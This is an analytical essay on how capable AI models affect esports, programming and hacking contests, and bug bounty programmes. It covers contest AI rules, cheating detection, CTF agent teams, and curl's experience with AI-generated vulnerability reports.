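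Professional matches played from home are much more exposed. In March 2024, during live matches in the North American finals of Apex Legends, a shooting game, an intruder switched on cheats for two professionals without their consent. The organisers postponed the event. The attack was unusual because it made honest players look guilty, but an arena with its own machines and network would have been a harder target.

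Referees can't watch the millions of people who play ranked matches at home. The closest substitute is FACEIT, a separate service where Counter-Strike players can find matches if they install stricter anti-cheat software than Valve requires. Many serious players accept this intrusion in order to play with others who have accepted it too, which partly solves the lemons problem. It also leaves Valve's own matches with fewer of the players who most want to avoid cheaters.

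### Do ordinary players leave?

In a 2018 survey for Irdeto, 77% of players said they would probably stop playing a game online if they thought others were cheating. Irdeto sells anti-cheat protection, so its survey deserves at least as much caution as the ones in Skillz's lawsuit.

Players' behavior is harder to interpret. PUBG, a shooting game for 100 players, peaked at more than 3.2 million simultaneous players in January 2018, when its anti-cheat provider was banning around a million accounts a month. A year later its peak was about a third as high. Cheating may well have driven people away, but Fortnite, which offered a similar game for free, was growing rapidly at the same time. Counter-Strike, by contrast, set a record of more than 1.8 million simultaneous players in 2025, even though its players constantly complain about cheats and Valve has avoided kernel-level anti-cheat software.

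Cheating can do damage even where people stay, because it may spread among them. Ji Eun Kim and Milena Tsvetkova examined more than a million matches of a 100-player shooting game for players who began cheating after meeting cheaters. They found signs of contagion only among players who had both watched others cheat and lost to cheaters, each more than once. A publisher may therefore avoid most of the spread by keeping cheaters rare enough that most players meet one only occasionally. As with poker rooms, publishers' records could show how many newcomers leave because of cheaters, but no publisher seems to have released such figures.

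### Who watches machines play each other?

Some people watch computers play each other, though not many. The Top Chess Engine Championship has run since 2010 and streams its games almost around the clock. To avoid too many draws, the organisers use unbalanced openings, and the engines play each one twice with the colours reversed. The live audience usually numbers in the hundreds, and many of the viewers write engines or follow their development closely. By comparison, the 2024 League of Legends world championship final, played by humans, peaked at nearly seven million viewers, not counting Chinese platforms.

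Weaker programs can be more fun to watch than stronger ones. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle held a chess tournament for general-purpose chatbots, with Hikaru Nakamura and the popular streamer Levy Rozman among the commentators. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, where Grok repeatedly gave pieces away. Magnus Carlsen put Grok at around 800 Elo, the level of a beginner. Viewers probably came more for blunders that any club player could recognise, and for well-known people laughing at them, than for the quality of the chess.

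Salty Bet may have the most durable audience. The website has streamed fights between computer-controlled video-game characters since 2013, and viewers bet play money on the winner. Many of the fighters are badly made and some fights are extremely one-sided, but nobody can be sure which fights those will be until they start.

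## Can rankings from programming and hacking contests still show human skill?

Most programming and hacking contests have hundreds or thousands of entrants, who compete from home with nobody watching, whereas at an esports final a referee can stand behind every player. Cheating in these contests also affects people who never enter, because employers and universities use the rankings to choose between candidates.

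### Who relies on the rankings

Codeforces, the largest programming-contest site, holds rounds of about two hours with five or more problems. A judging program runs each submitted solution on hidden test cases and immediately accepts or rejects it. Entrants get an Elo-style rating, from under 1,200 for a "Newbie" to 3,000 or more for a "Legendary Grandmaster". A rating of 2,100 to 2,200 is around the top 1% of users, according to *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs*, a 2025 post by arvindr9, a former finalist in the university championship. He adds that many start-ups and trading firms hire based on Codeforces ratings and contest medals.

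The most prestigious medals come from two in-person events, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams. Olympiad medals can help with university admission. Security firms similarly consider results from hacking contests (CTFs).

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, quote a coach who said that contest techniques are almost never directly useful in industry, and that firms like contestants for their passion, teamwork and tolerance of stress. A high ranking was good evidence of those qualities because it was hard to get without them.

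Rankings also help beginners see that practice is working, for example when they place 400th in one contest and 300th in the next. A higher place may eventually get them an invitation from a better team.

### From 1,300 to a perfect score

In early 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode reached a Codeforces rating of about 1,300, a level that takes most people months of practice. By September 2024 an OpenAI model had reached 1,800. The table shows what happened next in the top contests.

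| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal | |
| AtCoder optimisation final, 2025 | OpenAI | Second | First, by about 9.5% |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Sixth, against 330 people | First |
| ICPC finals, 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | No team solved all 12 |
| AtCoder exact-solution final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
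| IOI, August 2026 | Nemotron-based system | 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 |

The human winner of the 2026 olympiad, Xu Qiwen of China, came first among nearly 400 contestants from over 90 countries and regions, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The ICPC finals due in Dubai in November 2026 have been postponed to April 2027, so there is no university result for this year.

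OpenAI's 8,300 points were a perfect score, since the five problems were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026). AtCoder had offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first. The organisers chose a problem meant to favour people for the optimisation final, as Understanding AI reports, but still gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. Przemysław Dębiak, the previous year's winner, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's optimisation score.

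Most of those systems belonged to laboratories, whereas someone cheating in an online round uses whatever is on sale. That is now enough even for the hardest rounds. On 21 November 2026, 519 people competed in a Codeforces round for contestants rated 1,900 or more. Eleven of them submitted a solution to one problem about a two-player game, and only the winner of the round got it right, with ten minutes to go. Five days later, journalists gave the problem to three models in a test described in 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. Both programs agreed with a slow but reliable method on every one of ten thousand small cases. (Claude Opus 5.5, which had no access to tools in that run, returned only a command for testing its own guess.)

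The models worked on one problem and the contestants on seven, so the times aren't strictly comparable. But a cheat can open seven windows.

### Rules that kept tightening

Operators responded with a series of bans, each of which lasted until the models outgrew it.

| From | Contests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Codeforces rounds | No solutions, hints or debugging from AI. Translation and minor code completion stay legal |
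| November 2024 | AtCoder beginner and regular contests | AI may only speed up typing or translate in set formats |
| July 2025 | Upper division of AtCoder's regular contests | Revised AI rules |
| October 2025 | All AtCoder contests with exact solutions | Ban reaches the hardest series and covers AI code completion |
| 29 August 2026 | AtCoder's short optimisation contests | Generative AI banned, except for set translation tasks and named completion tools |
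| Date not set | AtCoder's long optimisation contests | A human-only division and a with-AI division |

In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024), AtCoder explained that it was restricting AI use because users were unhappy and contests had become much less enjoyable, although AI had not significantly affected ratings overall. It exempted its hardest series, the Grand Contest, because it planned to set only problems there that AI couldn't solve, but that plan lasted less than eleven months.

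Code completion shows how hard it is to separate acceptable tools from unacceptable ones. These tools finish a line of code as the programmer types, and in 2024 AtCoder allowed them for speed. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) banned them because the suggestions had become good enough that a contestant might receive part of a solution without wanting it. Contestants must also avoid AI summaries in search results, but they may still use code that an AI wrote before the contest.

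The optimisation contests, in which entrants keep improving a score over hours or days, had a different rule. Entrants could consult a chatbot but couldn't set up a program that repeatedly generated code, ran it and improved it. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some chatbot services began running such loops after an ordinary request, so an entrant could break the rule without knowing. AtCoder proposed allowing standard chatbots in the long contests, then withdrew the idea on 30 July 2026 and asked users about two divisions instead.

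AtCoder banned chatbots from its short heuristic contests (AHCs). It also worried that people with expensive subscriptions were getting better models and more attempts. But it doesn't expect to keep tightening the rules indefinitely, because writing a lot of code without AI is becoming unusual. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) describes a possible later system in which everyone uses one official AI service with the same fixed credit.

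Neither site can enforce much of this. Codeforces treats matching programs from two contestants as evidence of cheating, unless the code was already public. A user objected that an AI can write a different program each time. The site's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, replied that Codeforces also can't tell whether someone is working alone or with a large team, and that nobody can strictly enforce every rule online. He was relying on most people to be honest.

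Other users suggested asking AI companies to refuse contest problems while a round is on. That might have worked for a while in 2024, but companies can't block a model that a cheat runs on their own computer. Ginsburg also describes a much smaller model, small enough to run on a powerful home computer, that scored 468 points on the 2025 olympiad problems, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. To reach that score, it needed a procedure that wrote many solutions, tested them and refined them.

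### How much hidden AI use is there?

Pan and colleagues presented the fullest study of the question at CHI 2026, the main conference on human–computer interaction. They interviewed 37 people, including contestants, problem setters, coaches and contest-site staff, and surveyed 207 contestants from around the world. They also collected records from 336 rated Codeforces rounds from 2022 to 2025, with 4.8 million entries and 64 million submissions.

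The survey found near-agreement on the principle and much less confidence in its enforcement.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Using AI in an official contest is essentially cheating | 89% |
| I will follow the organisers' rules | 88% |
| Contestants should have to disclose AI use | 76% |
| I trust organisers to enforce the rules fairly | 61% |
| I am satisfied with how organisers handle AI now | about half |

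The interviews suggest that people who cheat have become organised. Some paste every problem into a model in the opening minutes. Others buy solutions in Telegram groups and have a model rewrite them so that no two copies match. As a sting, volunteers planted deliberately fragile solutions in these groups, and hundreds of submissions failed together on an obscure test case. A staff member at Luogu, a Chinese site, said they could catch 200 AI users in an evening and see them back the next week under new names. One interviewee who had condemned AI cheating later appeared on a volunteer-run list of suspected cheats. He denied using a model but admitted he had borrowed ideas from classmates. He opened a new account instead of appealing.

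Official penalties show little of this. Codeforces removed 2–3% of entrants in its two lowest divisions, about 1.8% in the second division and 0.18% in the first. The rates didn't jump after the September 2024 rule, and they fell slightly in two divisions. Stronger contestants may well cheat less, but organisers on some sites told the researchers that they mostly run their AI detectors on beginners' contests.

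Pan and colleagues used two indirect signs to look for cheaters the site had missed. The share of accepted solutions written in Python rose after late 2024, although contestants normally use C++. More contestants also solved problems at almost perfectly regular intervals, as a script might.

The timing evidence is weaker than it looks because someone who solves three problems leaves only two gaps to compare. Gaps of 20 and 22 minutes would count among the most extreme cases of regular timing, yet if gaps varied at random, roughly one in 25 honest contestants with three solves would be that regular. Tens of thousands of extreme cases among 4.8 million entries could therefore include many honest ones. The rise over time is stronger evidence than the total, but it could partly reflect bigger rounds.

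Pan and colleagues also conclude that false accusations are extremely rare, because one site reversed only a handful of its thousands of penalties. That inference is shaky, since the site's staff said that appeals in AI cases rarely succeed, and a wrongly punished contestant can open a new account instead of appealing. Pan and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that they could not interview anyone who runs Codeforces.

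So we can't tell from the records how many online ratings are honest. But the survey suggests that about four in ten contestants don't fully trust the organisers to enforce the rules, which is enough to lower the value of an honest rating.

### Why agents broke the standard hacking contest

Most CTFs use a format called Jeopardy, after the American quiz show. The organisers publish a board of challenges, such as a flawed website or a badly encrypted message, and a team earns points for each flag it submits. Scoring is usually dynamic, meaning a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it, so the hardest may be worth ten times as many points as the easiest.

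Capture-the-flag contests suit AI agents well. A flag is either right or wrong, so an agent can check whether it has solved a challenge. The challenge is usually a small program that fits into a model's working memory, failed attempts do little harm, and models can learn from thousands of solutions published by past contestants. Include Security contrasts this with paid security testing, where the tester searches a huge system with no flag to confirm that a finding is real.

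An agent won the BSidesSF hacking contest in 2026. Sixteen teams solved every challenge that year, and every challenge had at least 25 solves. In 2025, only the winning team had come close to solving them all, although the 2026 challenges weren't much easier. The leading teams' software watched for new challenges, started several agents on each and submitted the flag as soon as an agent found it. The winners ran several models in parallel, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. Ties were broken by speed, so the teams with the fastest software took the top places.

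### Is the CTF scene dead?

The best-known essay declaring the end of capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests is kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead*, published on 1 May 2026. Its author had won Australia's largest CTF several times and later played for TheHackersCrew, a team that usually ranked near the top of CTFtime, the main international league table. The essay argues that open online contests now reward whoever can run the most AI agents for longest. It also argues that beginners turn to AI before they have learned the skills it replaces, because so many teams above them on the scoreboard use it, and that good challenge writers have less reason to spend weeks on a puzzle that an agent will finish in minutes.

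The essay's main factual claim, that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill, is well supported for open events of easy and medium difficulty. The BSidesSF results are hard to explain otherwise. Michael Debono of the security firm OtterSec reports that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has been shrinking at every level of event, as would happen if everyone had the same help. In the hardest contests, results still separated strong human teams from weak ones in the spring, as the essay concedes. But players reach those finals through easier qualifiers, which agents can solve.

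The claim that contests have become pay-to-win has some support, since a $100 subscription was too slow to reach the top ten at BSidesSF. But the winners have published their software, so the remaining advantage is having the money to run it. Nobody has compared teams' spending with their results.

The essay's claims about people leaving are its weakest. It says that respected teams have stopped playing or play with fewer people, that the CTFtime table has become unrecognisable, and that Plaid CTF, one of the most admired events, no longer runs, but it gives no counts. CTFtime adds up points from the events a team enters, so a strong team can fall down the table because it stopped playing or because it was beaten, and on 1 May the season was only four months old. Volunteers run most CTFs, and an event can end because its organisers graduate or lose interest. The 688 teams on the 2026 BSidesSF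 scoreboard are some evidence that people are still playing, though that number doesn't show how many of the teams consisted mainly of agents.

Still, a participation count might not show the damage. The people the author describes losing interest compete internationally and find bugs professionally. In a market with hidden quality, the most desirable participants tend to leave first, so a contest could keep its number of entrants steady for years while losing the people who made a high place worth having.

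### What organisers could do instead

OtterSec responded by committing $100,000 to events that try new formats (Debono, 2026, *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*). It also said it would sponsor far fewer Jeopardy contests and urged other sponsors to do the same. Debono's sample application has a budget of $5,000, so the fund could pay for about 20 experiments of that size.

The most obvious remedy is to write harder problems, but AtCoder tried this with its Grand Contest and gave up in less than a year. Debono describes spending months on a new challenge, which a model released the day before the event solved on its first attempt. Players told Include Security that the hardest challenges for AI are often the "guessy" ones or those where the documentation contradicts the code, and people tend to dislike the guessy ones too. Harder problems also shut out beginners, who need short, typical ones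 to learn what the game is.

Some contests now give hard challenges a larger share of the points. Suppose a CTF has 40 challenges worth 50 points each that agents can solve, and one worth 500 that they can't. A team that only runs agents gets 2,000 points and beats a team without AI that solves the hard challenge and 25 others, for 1,750. If the easy challenges are worth 10 points each, the agents' total falls to 400 and the human team wins with 750. But a skilled team that also runs agents gets 900, so the scoring rewards human skill but teams still need AI to win. The next model may also solve the hard challenge, and then this scoring would no longer reward human skill.

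Debono prefers relative scoring, in which a team's points depend on how well its solution performs against other teams' solutions. Two older formats also work this way. In king of the hill, organisers repeatedly run teams' bots or strategies against each other. In attack and defence, each team protects its own copy of a flawed service while breaking into the others'. Debono criticises king of the hill because it often adds up points from every round, which punishes a team that takes longer to find a better idea. Debono's objections to attack and defence are that it needs several people per team and that tricks that have little to do with finding flaws can decide it.

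In June 2026 he tried his own version, a shooting game that teams had to reverse-engineer so they could write bots and cheats to beat each other. The scoreboard matched the effort teams had put in, and one team won games by noticing a blind spot in a rival's bot and waiting there. But he doesn't know how to adapt the format to websites or cryptography.

AtCoder's optimisation contests score entrants by how good their solutions are, with no maximum score, but OpenAI's system still won the 2026 final. An agent can keep trying small changes and keep those that raise the score. Relative scoring can rank teams that all use agents, but it doesn't ensure that differences in rank come from the skill of the people on those teams.

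Other remedies try to keep AI out by monitoring contestants. The Universal Cup, a league for top programming teams, now requires contestants to record their screens, arvindr9 notes, and Debono suggests live rounds in which players share their screens and race to solve a challenge without AI. But screen recording and sharing don't show what a contestant does on a second computer. Chess.com addressed that problem with two cameras and a microphone at prize events with a few hundred players. Codeforces rounds are much larger, averaging about 14,400 entries in Pan and colleagues' data. One problem setter they interviewed wanted the site to supply locked-down software for everyone to use, but a site manager replied that it would be expensive, fail on some people's computers and start an arms race.

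One of their contestants proposed a cheaper "audit lottery", in which the organisers pick random accepted solutions and ask the contestants to explain their code. Coaches already catch students who can't explain their own code. Checking 5% of all entrants would mean 720 interviews a round. Checking 5% of the top 200 would take only ten, and a cheat who finished in the top 200 in 20 rounds would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one interview. A careful cheat could study the solutions beforehand, but learning to explain seven hard ones convincingly takes a lot of work. This looks like the best value of the measures that online sites haven't widely adopted.

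In-person contests can still show human skill, because organisers of events such as the ICPC and the IOI search contestants on the way in and give them computers without internet access. But travel is expensive, seats are few, and an on-site final protects little if an online qualifier decides who gets there. Programming contests are less exposed to that last problem than hacking contests. The ICPC's regional rounds also take place in person, so a student can advance from a university team to the world finals without depending on an online ranking, whereas most CTF players have no similar route.

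That leaves separate divisions, which AtCoder plans. Staff at contest sites objected that a with-AI division favours whoever can pay for the best models, though AtCoder's fixed credits would help with that. They also objected that a human-only division still has to find people who secretly use AI, and that people have a reason to cheat if its title is the one employers respect. Contestants split almost evenly, about 40% to 37%, over allowing some AI in upper divisions while keeping it out of lower ones. Freestyle chess suggests that human partners may not matter for long in the with-AI division. Even so, a with-AI division lets people use AI openly, and organisers can stop arguing about code completion.

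### Can contests survive as a pastime?

Many competitors think the alarm is overdone. ko_osaga (2024), in *Rumination on AI and competitive programming*, pointed out that solving a contest problem never contributed anything new to the world, because the setter already knows the answer. People solve these problems because they enjoy it, just as they still play chess. ko_osaga had recently enjoyed Sudoku competitions while knowing that a computer could win in a second, and expected the olympiad and the university finals to continue unchanged because organisers can keep AI out of the room.

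The CTF essay replies that chess bans engines during play, though players use them before and after games, and that nobody would watch or enter a tournament where everyone followed an engine's moves. ko_osaga largely agrees, and in the same post supports banning AI in online contests and predicts that online ratings will no longer mean much.

The comparison with chess also fails for reasons that neither side mentions. Chess sites pair players of similar rating, so a cheat soon stops facing casual players, whereas a programming round ranks everyone on one list. Cheating is also easier to detect in chess, because a game has dozens of moves to compare with an engine's choices. A programming round yields only a few short programs, and a correct program doesn't show who thought of it. Some people also enter programming contests to help them get a job, but few play online chess for that reason.

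Solving old problems for pleasure, or using AI to learn from them, survives easily because people have less to gain from cheating when nobody is ranking them. Pan and colleagues found that contestants already ask models for hints and explanations after a contest. The CTF essay similarly recommends that beginners in hacking learn on practice sites such as picoGym and Hack The Box.

Some online contests were already in decline before AI was good at them. Google ended Code Jam in 2023, when the best models were still far below strong human contestants. By September 2024, ko_osaga had listed Code Jam and Topcoder as gone and AtCoder's contests as less frequent. As with online poker, a later decline would not by itself show that machines caused it.

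### What an employer can still learn from a ranking

A perfect score in an unsupervised contest is now weak evidence of skill, since even a small share of AI users can outnumber the people who earned one honestly. Older ratings are still useful because Codeforces shows how a user's rating changed after every contest, and a rating of 2,400 reached in 2021 can't have come from a language model. This only helps people who were competing by then. For newer contestants, Pan and colleagues suggest comparing online ratings with in-person results, and reviewing anyone whose online rating jumps by 500 points while their in-person results stay poor.

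Supervised contests still attract employers' money. NWERC's *Northwestern Europe Regional Contest 2026* (2026) lists the trading firms Jane Street, Jump Trading and Susquehanna as sponsors of the ICPC regional round held in Karlsruhe in late November 2026, along with Google DeepMind, whose models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 finals. The regional round drew 139 teams from 75 universities, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford team takes gold medal in the Northwestern European Regional Programming Contest*. ICPC counted 60,948 students over the whole contest year. Sponsorship may partly reflect contracts from earlier years, but it also lets firms meet good programmers whose results they can trust.

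People who can't get into the in-person contest lose out. The 139 teams have 417 contestants, all from universities that enter teams. Anyone with an internet connection can join a Codeforces round, and Pan and colleagues' interviewees included competitors from Egypt, Iran, Belarus and Brazil. For a talented programmer at a little-known university, an online rating was a way to get noticed by a firm that would never have visited the campus.

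## What happens to bounties when finding a flaw becomes cheap?

A hacking contest exists to show who solved the problem, while a company with a bug bounty mostly wants to know about the flaw. A cheap machine that finds more flaws should therefore help the company, but people still have to read the reports and fix the flaws. In 2026, after AI had made flaws cheap to find, several well-known programmes cut their rewards or stopped taking reports.

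### Who does which half of the work

Under a bounty, an outside finder searches at her own expense and earns a reward only if she reports a real flaw. The software's owner pays the reward, reads every report, including the wrong ones, and fixes the real flaws.

The owner's half can be a lot of work, as curl shows. Curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in devices such as phones, cars and televisions, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). An earlier post by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and still a lead developer, describes how the project handled each report (*From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg, 2025). A team of seven maintainers usually answered within an hour. They tested any sample code, questioned the reporter and decided whether the problem was real. This took from a few hours to several days and usually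 occupied more than one of them. If the problem was real, they rated its severity (low, medium, high or critical), wrote a patch, and published an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.

The finder's costs used to keep this work within bounds. Sending a report pays if

p × R > c

where p is the chance that the owner accepts the flaw as real, R is the reward and c is what the report costs to produce. curl's bounty paid a little over $100,000 for 87 flaws, or about $1,150 each. At that price, someone who put $300 worth of work into a report needed odds better than 26%. If an AI model writes the report for $1, odds of one in 1,150 are enough. The owner's cost of reading it hasn't changed.

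In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quoted an example from the security firm Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time. That makes 9 cents to produce a finding and $36 to check it. (Contrast Security sells security tools, so it may have picked a striking case.)

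### What happened at curl

curl launched its bounty in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for software owners. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that several large software companies pay into. In the early years more than 15% of reports described a real flaw. Quality began to slip in the second half of 2024, and in 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%. Many reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop. His talk dissects one that cited a function curl doesn't contain and a crash that doesn't happen. Other reports came from people whose AI tools had misled them less obviously.

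The team reviews about 7 reports (1/0.15) for every real flaw when 15% of reports are valid, and 20 when 5% are. Stenberg says each review takes hours to days. At a cautious guess of four hours per review, the review time for each real flaw rose from 27 hours to 80, not counting repairs.

curl ended its rewards on 31 January 2026 and asked people to report through GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg suspected that the money was attracting the junk. Figures he got from HackerOne only partly support this, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's soared. Something besides money must have singled curl out, and Stenberg leaves open what it was.

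Reports did drop at first, though Stenberg warned in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 that the move away from HackerOne might explain it. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub's reporting tool lacked basic features such as private team notes. Volume then doubled, and by late April the confirmed share was back at 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one day that month it received 18, equal to two months' worth two years earlier, according to his email of 18 May 2026.

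| Period | Reports a week | Share confirmed | Reviews per real flaw | Real flaws a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 | about 15% | 7 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 | below 5% | over 20 | under 0.2 |
| Spring 2026 | about 8 | 15–16% | 6 to 7 | 1.2 |

The reports may have improved because ending the rewards drove off people who submitted bad ones in the hope of a payout, or because the models got better in the same few months. The second explanation looks stronger, because Stenberg polled maintainers of other projects and found the same improvement at dozens of them, including Firefox, which still pays bounties. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that fabricated reports had practically vanished since the spring and that all of the hundreds of reports he had recently received involved AI.

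### Why accurate reports are harder to handle

A maintainer can close a made-up report as soon as she sees that the function it names doesn't exist. A plausible report needs a full review, and if it's right, the flaw also needs a fix and an advisory. At four hours a review, curl's reports took about 14 hours a week in 2025, with a real flaw to fix about every six weeks. By spring 2026 they took over 30 hours a week, with more than one flaw to fix each week. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days in a row that month. Reviewing ten reports a day takes 40 hours of work daily, or five people working full time.

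Many accurate reports also describe things that hardly matter. Anthropic scans important open-source projects for free, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) goes through a batch of 45 vulnerabilities that the company reported in November.

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
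| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, and nobody could dismiss them at a glance. The 11% confirmed share also slightly understates Anthropic's results, since curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. But Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for a fix. Anthropic sent 25 more findings in early December, and curl put them off until after its next release.

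Ignoring minor flaws doesn't work either. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue one. Attackers can also run the same tools that reporters use.

curl did manage to ignore everything for a month. In July 2026 it took no vulnerability reports at all, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recounts how the maintainers rested and went back to work they had neglected. The maintainers feared an avalanche in August, but only seven reports came in the first week, one of them real, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026. Stenberg knew of no resulting attack, though he added that it was too early to be sure. The peace didn't last, as October showed.

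Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent reports fell below high severity. Public reporting lets attackers see those flaws slightly earlier, but it does seem to have brought help. By late November, volunteers were taking up public reports and submitting fixes, and curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 21 November 2026. Many contributors use AI too, and some send long explanations of changes they don't seem to understand, so curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

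curl had published 45 CVEs by Stenberg's weekly email of 18 September 2026. It added 24 in October, and his email of 5 December 2026 lists 19 more waiting for the next release. That would make 88 in a year when curl offered rewards only in January, against the 87 flaws that the bounty confirmed in almost seven years.

### How other programmes changed their prices

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new submissions in March 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for repairing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said the balance between finding and repairing had shifted and it needed to rethink the incentives. As a result, the JavaScript platform Node.js stopped offering rewards, though it still accepts reports. In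 April the software company Nextcloud paused its own bounty, citing a flood of poor reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, more than quadrupled in three weeks of March, and that most were false or of low quality.

Google still pays bounties but has changed the amounts, SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports. It raised the top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack on the Titan M security chip in Pixel phones that needs no action from the victim and survives a restart. In Chrome, some rewards fell to a tenth of what they were. The base reward for a memory bug there is now $500, with more for bugs that attackers can reach and exploit. Google wants Chrome reports to contain little more than a program that triggers the bug, because its own tools can now write the explanation.

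This makes sense if a reward should buy something the owner wouldn't have got otherwise. If ten people run the same model on the same code, they will find many of the same bugs. The first to report a bug gets paid, though the owner would have learned of it from the others anyway. The prize contests in the earlier Tullock example also produced more effort as effort got cheaper, but their sponsor didn't have to read ten copies of the same work. Unlike these duplicated bugs, an attack on a security chip is still beyond most people and programs.

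Under its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Mozilla gives its internal tools seven days to find a bug first, because outsiders had been racing them to the same bugs. It also requires a simple test case that reproduces the flaw, and keeps the top reward for attacks that break out of Firefox's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and replaced cash with merchandise for the least important findings. Then, for reports from 27 July 2026 onwards, it split its bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one (GitHub, 2026).

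| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for GitHub's better rates with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Someone with a good AI model can easily produce seven low ones, so the rule selects people who check their AI's output, not people who work without AI. That is what GitHub wants, and its earlier rules already welcomed AI tools as long as a person validated the results.

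Google's programme for its open-source software stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. It still accepts reports about the software's supply chain, the process that builds and distributes it. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* that Google called the vast majority of automated submissions invalid and plans to give an update in early 2027.

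That sounds like the opposite of curl's experience in the same month. Rewards could explain part of the difference, since Google was still paying, which made even a report with poor odds worth sending. But Google and curl may also differ in what they count as a bad report. In March, Google had complained of reports about real coding mistakes in places that no attacker could reach. Stenberg would classify many of those as "just a bug" rather than slop.

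### Bounties also grew

Other figures show bounties growing. Google paid a record $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 in 2024 (*Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*, heise online). The average per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. Google expected to pay a higher total in 2026, despite the lower prices for Chrome bugs. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers (*Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*, Abdullahi, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards and added bonuses that can bring the reward for an exceptional critical finding to $172,000 (*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec, 2026).

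HackerOne had a record third quarter in 2026, up 22% from the second, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). A platform's growth is weaker evidence than a company's payouts, because a flood of reports also brings the platform business.

In its spring figures, HackerOne reported that submissions had grown 76% in a year while the share it confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. Repair improved by only 19%. If that means 19% more repairs, and owners used to fix every confirmed flaw, they would now leave about a third of them unfixed (1 − 1.19/1.76).

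The programmes that stopped paying were mostly small or depended on shared funds and volunteers. Those that raised their top rewards belonged to large companies with security staff who could handle the reports. Google appears in both groups because it runs several programmes, and the one it paused covers free software.

### Which remedies work?

Ending rewards is the simplest remedy. At $1,150 each, curl's 88 flaws would have cost about $100,000, as much as its bounty paid out in almost seven years. A project like curl now gets most of those reports for free. But ending rewards didn't keep the number of reports down, and it removes the reason for a specialist to spend weeks on a flaw that AI misses. The curl maintainers can't know what those specialists would have found this year. Ending rewards suits a well-known project with little money better than it suits a company whose hardest-to-find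 flaws are worth a great deal to criminals.

An entry fee works on the finder's side of the sum. Suppose she pays a deposit D and gets it back if the flaw is real. If her report costs almost nothing to produce, she gains by sending it when

p × R > (1 − p) × D

With a reward of $1,150, a deposit of about $200 is enough to deter anyone with less than a 15% chance of earning it. Stenberg rejected fees when he ended the bounty, because collecting money across borders and handling disputes takes work, and because a fee would deter some people with genuine findings. For many of them, $200 is a lot of money. A deposit also does nothing to reduce accurate reports, which have been curl's main problem since March, because their authors get the money back.

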